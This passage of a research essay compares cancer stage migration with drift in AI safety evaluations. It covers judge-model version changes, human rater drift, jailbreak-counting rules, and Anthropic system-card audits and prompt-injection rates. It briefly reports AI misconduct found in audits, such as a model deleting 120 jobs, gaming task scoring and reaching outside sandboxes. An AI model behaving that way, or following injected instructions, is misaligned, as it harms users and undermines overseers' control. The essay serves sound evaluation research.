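The problem has come back with PSMA-PET, a newer prostate cancer scan named after the protein its tracer binds to. In a randomised trial, its sensitivity for metastatic disease was 85%, compared with 38% for conventional scans. Van der Velden, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use of PSMA imaging in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer*, studied 3,644 Dutch men whose cancer had spread but was at a stage that normally still responds to hormone treatment. The share staged with the new scan rose from 8% to 62% between 2016 and 2021. Median survival was 78.3 months for men who had the new scan and 40.0 months for men who had only conventional scans.

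The researchers attribute this gap to earlier detection, stage migration and the choice of younger, fitter men for scanning, and warn that it is not a benefit of the scan. Blood tests support their explanation. They indicate that men classed as having a high volume of disease after the new scan had much less cancer than men classed the same way after conventional scans alone. The median level of PSA, a protein that tends to rise with the amount of prostate cancer, was 61 nanograms per millilitre in the first group and 245 in the second.

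We don't know how much each cause contributed. The Dutch hospitals nearly had the data to settle part of this question, because 1,085 of the 1,332 men who had the new scan also had a conventional one. Their scans could have served as an overlap run, in which people apply the old and new tools to the same cases in the same period. But the records contained only the doctors' final conclusion from both scans together, so nobody could tell how doctors would have classed each man from the old scan alone.

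### When the rules or the reader change

New staging rules can move patients to a different stage without any new scan. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Prognostic Stratification with the FIGO 2023 Staging System in Endometrial Cancer*, staged 2,969 Korean patients with cancer of the womb lining under the 2009 international rules and again under the 2023 rules, which take account of the tumour's type and some of its molecular features. About a fifth changed stage or substage, nearly all upwards. Five-year survival rose by 2.8 percentage points in stage I but fell by 1.5 points in stage II.

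Many patients changed stage, but this did not produce a Will Rogers effect. The patients who moved from stage I to stage II had a five-year survival rate of 85.4%, below the 87.5% of those already in stage II. They had been the worst cases in stage I and were slightly worse than average in stage II, so their move raised the average survival rate in stage I and lowered it in stage II.

The new rules also predicted survival better. On a standard measure of how well stage predicts which of two patients will die first, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 2009 rules scored 0.823 and the 2023 rules 0.846. Doctors therefore have a good reason to adopt the new rules, even though doing so breaks the comparison with older figures. Staging the old patients again under the new rules can restore that comparison.

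A new tool can also move patients to a different stage by mistake. *Artificial intelligence for TNM staging in NSCLC* compared experts' staging of lung cancer with staging based on software that outlines tumours on PET scans. The software placed 88 of 306 patients in a later stage than the experts did and 11 in an earlier one, often because it had marked harmless tissue as tumour. Patients wrongly moved from stage III to stage IV are likely to be fairly typical of stage III, so moving them would hardly change survival in stage III but would raise it in stage IV. Higher survival in one late stage can therefore result from false alarms as well as from better detection.

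### Lead time and overdiagnosis

Most researchers now call the zero-time shift lead-time bias. Better detection has a third effect, overdiagnosis. Welch, Kramer and Black (2019) define it in *Epidemiologic Signatures in Cancer* as the diagnosis of cancers that would never otherwise have become evident. Patients with such cancers don't die of their cancers, so including them raises the survival rate.

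These effects are easy to confuse with stage migration because all of them can raise survival within a stage. They differ in what happens to the other figures:

| What changed | Survival within a stage | Survival of all patients | Cancer deaths in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients moved between stages (stage migration) | Can rise in every stage | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Doctors found the same cancers earlier (lead time) | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |
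| Doctors found more harmless cancers (overdiagnosis) | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |
| Treatment improved | Rises | Rises | Fall |

The survival of all patients, which exposed the stage migration in the Medicare data, is thus no protection against lead time or overdiagnosis.

In practice these effects occur together, sometimes alongside a real benefit. Tickle, Offman and colleagues (2026), in *Improved stage-specific survival in screen-detected breast cancer in Denmark*, compared women whose cancer was found by a screening programme with women who had never attended screening. Among those with stage IV cancer, five-year survival adjusted for deaths from other causes was 74.7% in the screened group and 32.4% in the unscreened group. Lead time must explain part of that gap. Some of it may be a benefit of screening, since 67% of the screened women had surgery, compared with 23% of the unscreened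 women, although surgeons may also have chosen the patients with the best prospects. The screened group had only 86 women, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. A single survival figure for all stage IV patients would hide the gap, and would rise if screening found a larger share of the cases.

### Gains that were real

The number of deaths from a cancer per 100,000 people is unaffected by how doctors stage it but does depend on how many people get it, so Welch and colleagues compared American death rates with diagnosis rates from 1975 to 2015. For Hodgkin's lymphoma, diagnoses were roughly stable while deaths fell steadily, which points to better treatment. For chronic myeloid leukaemia, deaths fell steeply around 2000, just as the drug imatinib came into use.

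In thyroid cancer, kidney cancer and melanoma, by contrast, diagnoses rose while deaths stayed flat. Welch and colleagues take this as a sign of overdiagnosis. They reasonably consider it too great a coincidence that these cancers really became more common while treatment improved each year by exactly enough to keep deaths flat.

Feinstein and colleagues had found an illusory gain in lung cancer, but a real one came later. *The Effect of Advances in Lung-Cancer Treatment on Population Mortality* (Howlader, Forjaz and colleagues, 2020) separated American lung cancer deaths by type of the disease. Among men with the non-small-cell type, new cases fell by 3.1% a year from 2008 to 2016, while deaths fell by 6.3% a year from 2013 to 2016, according to JNCCN 360, a news service for cancer doctors. Deaths fell about twice as fast as new cases, so the drop in cases could not explain all of the decline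 in deaths. Deaths began to fall faster when doctors started routinely testing tumours for mutations that new drugs could target. Clinical trials had already shown that those drugs prolong life.

Small-cell lung cancer works as a rough control group. It had fewer new treatments, and its death rate fell largely because fewer people got the disease, as *Proceedings of the 1st biannual bridging the gaps in lung cancer conference* notes. If a general change in how doctors recorded deaths had caused the fall, its effect should have shown up in both types of lung cancer.

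The cause of the fall in mortality is still disputed. *Association of Stage Shift and Population Mortality* objects that Howlader and colleagues had no direct evidence that the drugs were responsible, and examines a shift towards earlier diagnosis instead. If earlier diagnosis prevented deaths, that would be a real gain too.

Denmark has similar evidence. *Progress against lung cancer, Denmark, 2008–2022* (Steding-Jessen, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) used a single edition of the staging manual for 71,555 patients, so rule changes could not have moved patients between stages. Survival rose in every stage. Better scans could still have moved patients, but they should also have raised the rate of stage IV diagnoses, which fell. Deaths from lung cancer fell from 72 to 52 per 100,000 men and from 54 to 43 per 100,000 women. The survival gain in the earliest stage, IA, is the weakest evidence,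 because 85% of cancers at that stage are found by accident on scans done for other reasons, and some of those would never have caused illness.

Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, proposed dividing the death rate by the rate of new cases, so that a change in how many people get a cancer would not hide a change in how well doctors treat it. *The Mortality-to-Incidence Ratio Is Not a Valid Proxy for Cancer Survival* replies that most people who die in a given year were not diagnosed that year. A woman who died of breast cancer in 2009 might have been diagnosed in 1994. Overdiagnosis also distorts the ratio, because it adds new cases without adding deaths. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative than combining them.

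### How far the comparison with AI holds

All of this work measured outcomes by deaths, which are counted the same way whichever scanner a hospital uses. In AI safety, the detection tool usually also defines the outcome. OpenAI, for example, has no separate record of deceived users against which to check the deception rate its monitor measures.

Some events can be confirmed largely without relying on a judge model. When Claude Opus 5 deleted the 120 jobs in Anthropic's audit, its command log was enough to establish the deletion, whatever score the judge model gave. Outside the laboratory, people can count stolen money or destroyed files. But serious events of this kind are rare, and how many become known depends on how many people use a model, what they use it for and whether anyone reports the harm. These counts also miss lies that nobody notices. They could confirm a large change in safety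 between two models, but they are unlikely to show whether a deception rate fell from 2.1% to 1.6%.

Hospitals and AI developers also have different incentives. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* discusses a measure of how thoroughly surgeons examine lymph nodes in lung cancer. A more thorough search causes stage migration, which improves a hospital's survival figures within each stage even if no patient benefits. An AI developer that searches more thoroughly for problems usually publishes a worse figure, which gives it a reason to search less.

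Lead-time bias has almost no counterpart in system cards, because a rate of misbehaviour isn't measured from a date of diagnosis. However, nobody can assume that a safety test that worked on last year's models will work on this year's, because of evaluation awareness and training on past tests. Oncology doesn't have this difficulty. A tumour doesn't change its appearance because it is being scanned, so a scanner that worked on last year's patients will very probably work on this year's.

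Cancer researchers can almost never re-examine earlier patients with newer tools. Feinstein and colleagues, for example, could not put patients from 1953 through a 1977 scanner. A developer that has kept an old model can compare it directly with a new one by running it through this year's audit, with new scenarios and a new judge, as often as its budget allows. Outside testers can do so only while they have access to the old model. The comparison can still be biased if the audit detects problems more readily in one model than in the other.

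Evaluators who no longer have the old model can still use its stored transcripts as Albertsen used the biopsy slides. When an old and a new grader score the same transcripts, any difference between their scores comes from the graders. But re-scoring can't show what a more thorough test would have found, because a transcript records only the behaviour that the old test provoked, just as a slide shows only the tissue that the needle took.

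## Experiments that score the same AI outputs twice

Several research teams have scored the same AI outputs twice, as Albertsen did with biopsy slides. The graders they tested include judge models, human raters and scoring rules.

### Three ways a new judge can differ from the old one

A team that uses a judge model usually replaces it when a newer version comes out, and often expects the newer version to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested that expectation in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They drew 348 research proposals from machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed, and kept the text fixed. Three judge models and their successors (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2) then scored proposals from this pool under the same instructions. All six are open-weight, so the researchers could make sure that no version changed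 partway through. They registered their main tests before generating the scores.

They describe a judge with a simple formula:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of a proposal on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w for the weight of each criterion. The judge adds up the weighted assessments, shifts the total by an offset b, and converts the result to a score with an increasing function g. A new version of the judge can change any of these. A change in b raises or lowers all the scores together. A change in w, such as giving more weight to novelty, changes how some proposals rank. If g becomes flatter, the judge gives good and bad proposals nearly the same score.

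These changes can produce the same average score. Suppose a judge scores three transcripts for how badly an AI model behaved. Each new judge below raises the average by one point.

| Transcript | Old judge | New judge, origin moved | New judge, order changed | New judge, resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

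Zhang and Yang found one example of each among their three updates. They measured the changes in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely the scores spread.

| Judge update | Average change in the wider pool | Share of the top 30% of proposals that changed | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, within the range of chance | 39% | Order |
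| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | Resolution |

The new Qwen was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals. It was also more lenient by a similar amount, 0.31 SD, on a separate anchor set of 48 proposals that the researchers put together to include both sound and flawed work.

Gemma's average score hardly changed, but only because large changes cancelled out. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. This was probably an improvement, because the old Gemma had scored flawed proposals too highly. The gap between its scores for sound and flawed anchors was 1.0 SD, compared with 3.9 SD for the new version. A team would have good reason to switch to the new judge, but could not compare its scores with the old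 ones.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. Its written comments hid the problem because they were specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. The fault was in turning that assessment into a number. Changing the randomness of the model's output made no difference, but rewording the instructions widened the spread of scores from 0.31 points to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. The same judge still told good work from bad on a set of 48 code reviews, so good performance on one task doesn't show that a judge is sound on another. If a judge failed like this in a safety audit, every AI model would get about the same score, and the audit would miss real improvements or declines.

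Some of the turnover in the top 30% is due to chance, because a judge that scores the same proposals twice doesn't select exactly the same ones. Zhang and Yang measured this chance turnover by running each version again. Replacing the judge added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Chance explains most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral but very little for Gemma.

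The two versions of a judge might also disagree because one knows more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. The facts were extracts written by another AI model, so better evidence from human experts might have narrowed the gap further.

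Two commercial updates changed the judge's strictness in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the wider pool. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient on the anchors than its "flash" model. Five replacements are too few to estimate how often judges become stricter, but they show that a replacement can't be assumed to be stricter.

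### Why one correction repairs the average but not the ranking

Adjusting for the average change in a judge's scores corrects a shift in origin, but not a change in order or a loss of resolution. In the example with three transcripts, this means subtracting one point from every new score. If only the origin moved, the results are 3, 5 and 7, the same as the old scores. If the order changed, they are 5, 3 and 7. The average is right again, but the judge still rates transcript A as worse than B. If resolution was lost, all three scores become 5, and no adjustment can recover the differences between the transcripts.

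A more elaborate formula doesn't solve this. If a correction always converts a higher score from the new judge into a higher corrected score, it leaves the outputs in the new judge's order, including every pair that the new judge reversed. To restore the old order, the correction would need information besides the score.

Zhang and Yang tried a correction that multiplies each score by one number and adds another. They estimated the two numbers on samples of the wider pool and tested the correction on the remaining proposals. When they used 80 proposals for the estimate, the correction typically removed 81% of Qwen's average shift but only 25% of Gemma's. Even when they fitted it to the whole pool, it removed less than 8% of the variation between proposals in how far the two versions disagreed. Randomness explains only part of the remaining variation, because rankings differed more between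 versions than between two runs of the same version.

The Gemma results show how badly a single correction can fail. The new judge was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the weakest third of the proposals but 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. If a team had estimated the correction on the weakest third and added 0.80 SD to every new score, the strongest third would have ended up 1.23 SD too high by the old standard. An AI developer would risk the same error if it estimated a correction on an old model's transcripts and applied it to those of a better-behaved new model.

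Corrections still help when the main change is a shift in the scale's origin. After the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 33% of proposals switched sides of the selection cut-off, and a correction estimated on the 48 anchors reduced this to 19%. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that only a change in the judge can move the scores of a fixed set of items, which is why anchors can be used to estimate the correction. The estimate can still mislead if the anchors are unlike the outputs that matter. For Gemma, the shift estimated from the anchors was 0.30 SD, nearly three times the shift in the wider pool.

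### More accurate judges and comparable scores

In an earlier study, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether newer or larger judges are better. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They used four datasets for which people had already supplied the correct verdicts. In three of them, the judge had to pick the better of two answers.

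Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a reliable gain. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up. On a dataset designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release improved reliably on the one before, and on the three datasets of paired answers, neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The largest Qwen3 judge scored 77% on one dataset, slightly below the 78% of the smallest.

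Judges with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, so the nearly constant accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next doesn't show that replacing one with the other is harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. One judge misses 50 of them and raises no false alarms, and another catches all 100 but also flags 50 harmless responses. Both are right about 950 responses, or 95%, but the first reports a harm rate of 5% and the second reports 15%. To tell whether a trend will hold under a different judge, a developer needs to know sensitivity and specificity separately. Zhang and Yang note that accuracy could also fail to reveal a collapse like Mistral's.

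Yang and colleagues found that more capable judges are less easily swayed by irrelevant features. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of those from the MiniMax releases. More capable judges also tended to be less swayed when an answer was padded with empty text. A newer judge may therefore give long-winded AI models lower scores than its predecessor did, which would change the comparison between a terse model and a wordy one.

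Asking the same judge several times helps little. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 raised its accuracy on the misleading dataset from 46.3% to only 48.2%, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. A developer that averages many runs of one judge will get a steadier score, but averaging won't remove the judge's bias.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied commercial services marking student essays, before and after two updates to Claude Sonnet and one each to Claude Opus, Amazon's Nova and Llama. All five updates changed how severely the judge marked, and the size and direction of the change varied, even within one family. Agreement in the scores also changed clearly in four of the five cases, although the study had predicted that only severity would change. For Claude Sonnet, agreement rose with one update and fell with the next. The models ran on a platform whose operator could also have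 changed other software, so the model updates may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the effect on the scores is the same for a developer that uses such a service as its judge.

### Human raters change their standards

Human raters' standards seem to drift, so they may not be a fixed reference for checking judge models. The best evidence of this drift comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor puts a question to two anonymous AI models. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them.

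In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only models whose versions had stayed fixed, such as a dated release of GPT-4. This differs from re-scoring a stored transcript because the pair of models stayed the same but every vote concerned new answers to a new question.

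Of the 18 models with enough votes to track individually, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time. The average rise across the 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Anyone who followed these models individually would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated, for each model, how much harsher the votes had been each month on pairs that did not include it. They then subtracted that amount from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Since votes on other models predicted nearly all of the change, separate faults in the individual models can't be the main explanation.

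Harder questions could also have affected all the models at once. The researchers didn't have the text of the questions, so they could not compare votes on identical ones. But adjusting for language, subject and difficulty only reduced the rise across all the pairs of fixed models from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy questions in English, the rise was still 1.30. It also appeared in votes from the same internet address over time, and people who joined the site later were harsher from their first vote. A change in the voters is the most likely explanation, although the questions may account for some of the rise.

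Voters continued to prefer the same models. During 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that chose one answer over the other showed no trend. In Zhang and Yang's terms, the origin of the voters' scale moved while the order stayed the same. That makes the drift easier to correct than Gemma's and explains why subtracting a monthly average worked so well here.

Drift of this size could hide real progress. If a developer used such votes to compare two models released six months apart, with drift of 1.40 points a month, the published figures would look equal if the new model drew about 8 points fewer "both are bad" votes by the old standard. Something similar happened across Chatbot Arena as a whole. By August 2024, the average model on the site would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 20.6%, compared with 19.4%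 at the start.

The votes can't show whether people noticed more flaws or tolerated fewer of them. In a safety measure, the first would be a gain in sensitivity and the second a change in the definition of a failure. The data also end in August 2024, so the rate of drift may have changed since.

Raters can also become more lenient over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea written by people. The human idea was the same both times, but participants were not told it would return. Between rounds, the team used the first ratings to adjust the system that selected the AI ideas, hoping to get better ideas for the second round.

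On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but the rating of the repeated idea also rose, by 0.44 points. When the researchers subtracted each participant's change in rating for that idea, what had looked like a modest gain became a loss of about 0.16 points.

This result is weaker than the one from Chatbot Arena. The rise in the repeated idea's rating was not statistically significant (P = 0.121), so the participants may not have become more lenient. The corrected figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, because each participant had only one repeated idea and individual ratings were noisy. The study shows that the raw gain of 0.29 was no evidence that the new selection method had worked, but it doesn't prove that the method failed. Repeating several ideas per participant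 would have allowed a firmer answer.

### Changing the rule for what counts

Some graders are fixed software rules, which don't drift but which people revise. *Rewarding Success as Risk* shows how such a revision can affect a comparison on a robot safety leaderboard, whose old evaluator penalised models for succeeding. The paper applies the old and revised evaluators to identical recordings of two models, π0 and SmolVLA. The robot had to complete a task while avoiding moving obstacles, and a lower cost score was supposed to mean safer behaviour.

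| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost, old evaluator | Average cost, revised evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The old evaluator made SmolVLA look safer and the revised one made π0 look much safer, although the robot's movements were the same. The cause was a faulty check for fallen objects, which compared an object's position with the wrong starting position. In a test where the robot never moved, the check reported a fall in 87% of trials with teapots. The software penalized falls only when the robot completed its task, so π0 received the false penalty far more often. Without it, the two models' total penalties were almost equal.

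The revised evaluator isn't neutral either, because it also adds cost for events in failed attempts, which account for nearly all of SmolVLA's extra cost. Some of that cost reflects real collisions. An obstacle had visibly shifted or tipped in 79% of the SmolVLA attempts where only the revised evaluator added cost for contact. But when both models completed the task, their costs were about the same. Re-scoring can't settle whether SmolVLA is less safe or just less capable, because that depends on how much a collision during a failed attempt should count.

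Rules for counting successful jailbreaks have a similar effect. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) searched automatically for prompts that would get harmful answers from four generations of Google's Gemma. The first version of the paper counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. The second counts only non-refusals that a judge model also labelled harmful. A model can answer a dangerous request with something harmless, so the two rules give very different success rates.

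| Rule for a successful attack | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| The model did not refuse and the response was harmful | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful successes by a factor of two to three. The factor was six to 16 when Mitra took attacks developed against one generation and tried them on another, because these attacks often avoided a refusal but rarely produced anything harmful. For requests for copyrighted material, the first version of the paper reported a success rate of 100% for every generation. The rates were between 16% and 34% under the stricter rule.

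Both rules rank the generations in the same order, with Gemma 3 the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least. But mixing figures from the paper's two versions exaggerates the improvement. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the success rate fell by about half under the first version's loose rule and by nearly two thirds under the second version's strict rule. Comparing Gemma 3's figure from the first version with Gemma 4's from the second would show a fall of more than four fifths.

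The stricter rule also depends more on the judge, because harmfulness is harder to judge than refusal. A larger judge model confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra checked. Agreement on harmfulness was otherwise weak, but it is hard to measure because the sample contained only six responses that the first judge had not called harmful.

Changing the scoring method can also reverse which model appears easier to attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that an earlier team had scored in two ways. It succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a fixed set of rules, but on 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet when scored by a judge model.

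### Re-scoring safety and alignment tests

The studies of successive judge versions used research proposals, student essays and general questions, so applying their results to alignment scores is an inference. Judging whether an AI model deceived someone may be easier than judging that material, because the evidence is in the transcript, or harder, because the deception may be subtle. Several researchers have re-scored safety outputs, but they compared different judges or different instructions rather than an old judge and its successor.

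Rewording a judge's instructions can greatly change how many responses it marks as harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six AI models to 400 harmful requests. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked all of them under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but defined harm the same way. The share of responses marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, while for GPT-4.1 it stayed between about 3% and 5%.

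Small differences in wording caused most of this. Some versions called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and others a "seasoned content safety specialist", and the second group marked more responses as harmful for most of the models. A developer might not think to mention such an edit, because nobody would expect it to affect a safety trend. Under one wording, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 each had 3.9% of responses marked harmful. Under another, the rates were 17.5% for Kimi and 5.2% for GPT-4.1.

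Changing the judge's instructions also moved the models' rates in different directions. Some instructions asked the judge to break a response into separate claims, and others asked it to assess the response as a whole. When the judge had an expert persona, switching to whole-response assessment raised DeepSeek's average rate from 20.6% to 29.8% but lowered MiniMax M2's from 2.4% to 0.4%, so no single correction factor could fix both.

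Two findings make this less alarming. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six models under every wording, so changing the wording did not hide a large difference between models. Much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, probably because people disagree about what counts as harm. In every other category it varied by 5.4 points or less, including 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons. A range that size could still hide a small improvement. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was most accurate.

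Even validated judges can fail on unusual material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges with 6,642 human labels, mostly for responses to jailbreak attacks, and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance.

The closest parallel to Anthropic's audit is *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), in which one AI model probed others and three judges scored every transcript. Agreement among the judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.63 for complying with harmful requests, 0.69 for gaming the task's scoring and 0.75 for flattering the user. Two of the judges, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.9. The third, MiniMax M2.5, agreed less with both, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.73. Replacing GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3 would therefore change the ranking of transcripts less than replacing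 either with MiniMax M2.5.

Alignment scores can also be quite robust. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Two judges both scored the same nearly five million responses. Their agreement on individual responses was 0.80 on a similar scale, and they ranked the eight models in the same order of susceptibility. With that many responses, the judges' random errors largely cancel out, and any remaining bias was evidently too small to change the ranking.

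Two judges can rank models in the same order and still give scores that aren't interchangeable. *VIAS* (2026) measured how well three small AI models complied with an organisation's values, then had a second judge re-score the same responses. The second judge's compliance rates were lower by nearly the same amount for each model (16.0, 17.3 and 17.2 points). Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.8% with the first judge and 44.8% with the second, while Mistral-7B scored 63.9% and 46.6%. Both judges put Mistral slightly ahead. But if Qwen had been last year's model, scored by the first judge, and Mistral this year's, scored by the second, compliance would have appeared to fall by 14 points.

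## What published safety reports show from one model to the next

Developers revise their tests for almost every release, so readers of published system cards can easily make the mistake of comparing a new model scored by one judge with an old model scored by another. Anthropic published at least seven cards for Claude models between April and November 2026. The cards describe the tests in enough detail to show what changed and, in some cases, how much the changes affected the figures.

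### How the Claude audit grew

Anthropic was already running its automated behavioural audit when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. For Opus 4.6, it added pilot sessions in which the tested model used a computer through its graphical interface. These sessions were part of the main audit by April 2026, when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. The investigator could also give the tested model real tools on isolated computers instead of inventing every result. The table compares the Mythos Preview audit with two later ones.

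| | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | April 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Scenarios | about 1,150 | about 1,600 | about 2,100 |
| Sessions per model | 2,300 | about 3,200 | about 4,100 |
| Investigators | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 and Mythos | two versions of Mythos 5 |
| Judge | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Alignment and character measures listed | 41 | 57 | 60 |
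| Examples of measures added since the previous column | – | bypassing human approval, security shortcuts, condescension | reaching outside the sandbox, harm in supposed simulations, motivated reasoning |
| Measures dropped since the previous column | – | falsely disclaiming tool results | none |

Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that its audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios, about the same number as before. But the testing had changed again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company had broadened it to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Anthropic also says there that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model to date. However, it reports in the Opus 5.5 card that in other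 tests, where the model worked as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

The November card, for Mythos 5.2, added more material. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a part of the audit about publishing harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download code. The Mythos 5.1 card had no such part. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the new card also compares four models on a white-box measure of evaluation awareness.

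Each new set of scenarios changes the case mix behind every average, even for measures that stay the same. The July and September audits still come close to an overlap run, because both used Mythos 5 as the judge and tested Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. If Anthropic published the averages in a table, a reader could subtract Opus 5's July score from its September score to see the effect of the new scenarios and investigators. Anthropic publishes them as charts, which make small shifts hard to measure but the order of the models easier to follow. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in July. It was still ahead in September, after Anthropic had added about 500 scenarios, with Mythos 5.1 between them.

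Rankings from different cards can't always be combined, however. In June, Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on broad measures of safety and alignment. In July, it found Opus 5 better than Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but its written audit findings do not compare Opus 5 with Mythos Preview. Both Opus 5 and Mythos Preview did better than Mythos 5, but this doesn't show which of the two is better. The description of Opus 5 as Anthropic's most aligned model to date needs that comparison.

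### The same model in two cards

Anthropic gives exact figures for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. Several models appear in two cards, so their figures show how a change in the test can affect the results. All the rates below are for models that reason before answering, without the protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to its products.

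| Model | Attacks on | Earlier card | Later card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | coding tasks | 7.03% (May) | 7.03% (June) |
| Opus 4.8 | tool use, up to 100 attempts | 9.6% (May) | 9.6% (June) |
| Opus 5 | web browsing | 3.70% (July) | 2.09% (September) |
| Sonnet 5 | web browsing | 0.93% (July) | 0.28% (September) |
| Mythos 5, later tested as Fable 5 | web browsing | 29.7% (June) | 6.04% (September) |
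| Mythos 5, later tested as Fable 5 | coding tasks | 0.45% (June) | 9.70% (September) |

Opus 4.8's figures match those in the May card to the last decimal place, so Anthropic probably copied them. Reusing them does no harm if the test is the same. When the test did change, Anthropic warned in the May card that the coding results "should not be compared to previous system cards", because the outside firm Gray Swan had trained a stronger automated attacker. The old attacker could no longer find successful attacks against the latest models.

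The browsing test changed between July and September. In June, Anthropic used 129 web environments and counted only attacks that the model saw. The July card repeats June's results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic probably used the same test in July. For the September card, Anthropic used 110 environments, chose them so that the model always saw the attack, and ran them inside Claude Cowork, one of its products. Opus 5's attack rate fell by 44% and Sonnet 5's by 70%, with no new version of either model.

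A shift of that size can reverse a comparison. On the September browsing test, about 23 of 1,100 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 29 of 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use. The gap is small enough to be chance, so the two models are probably about equally robust. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate of 2.64% with Opus 5's July rate of 3.70% would instead suggest that attacks succeed 29% less often against Fable 5.1.

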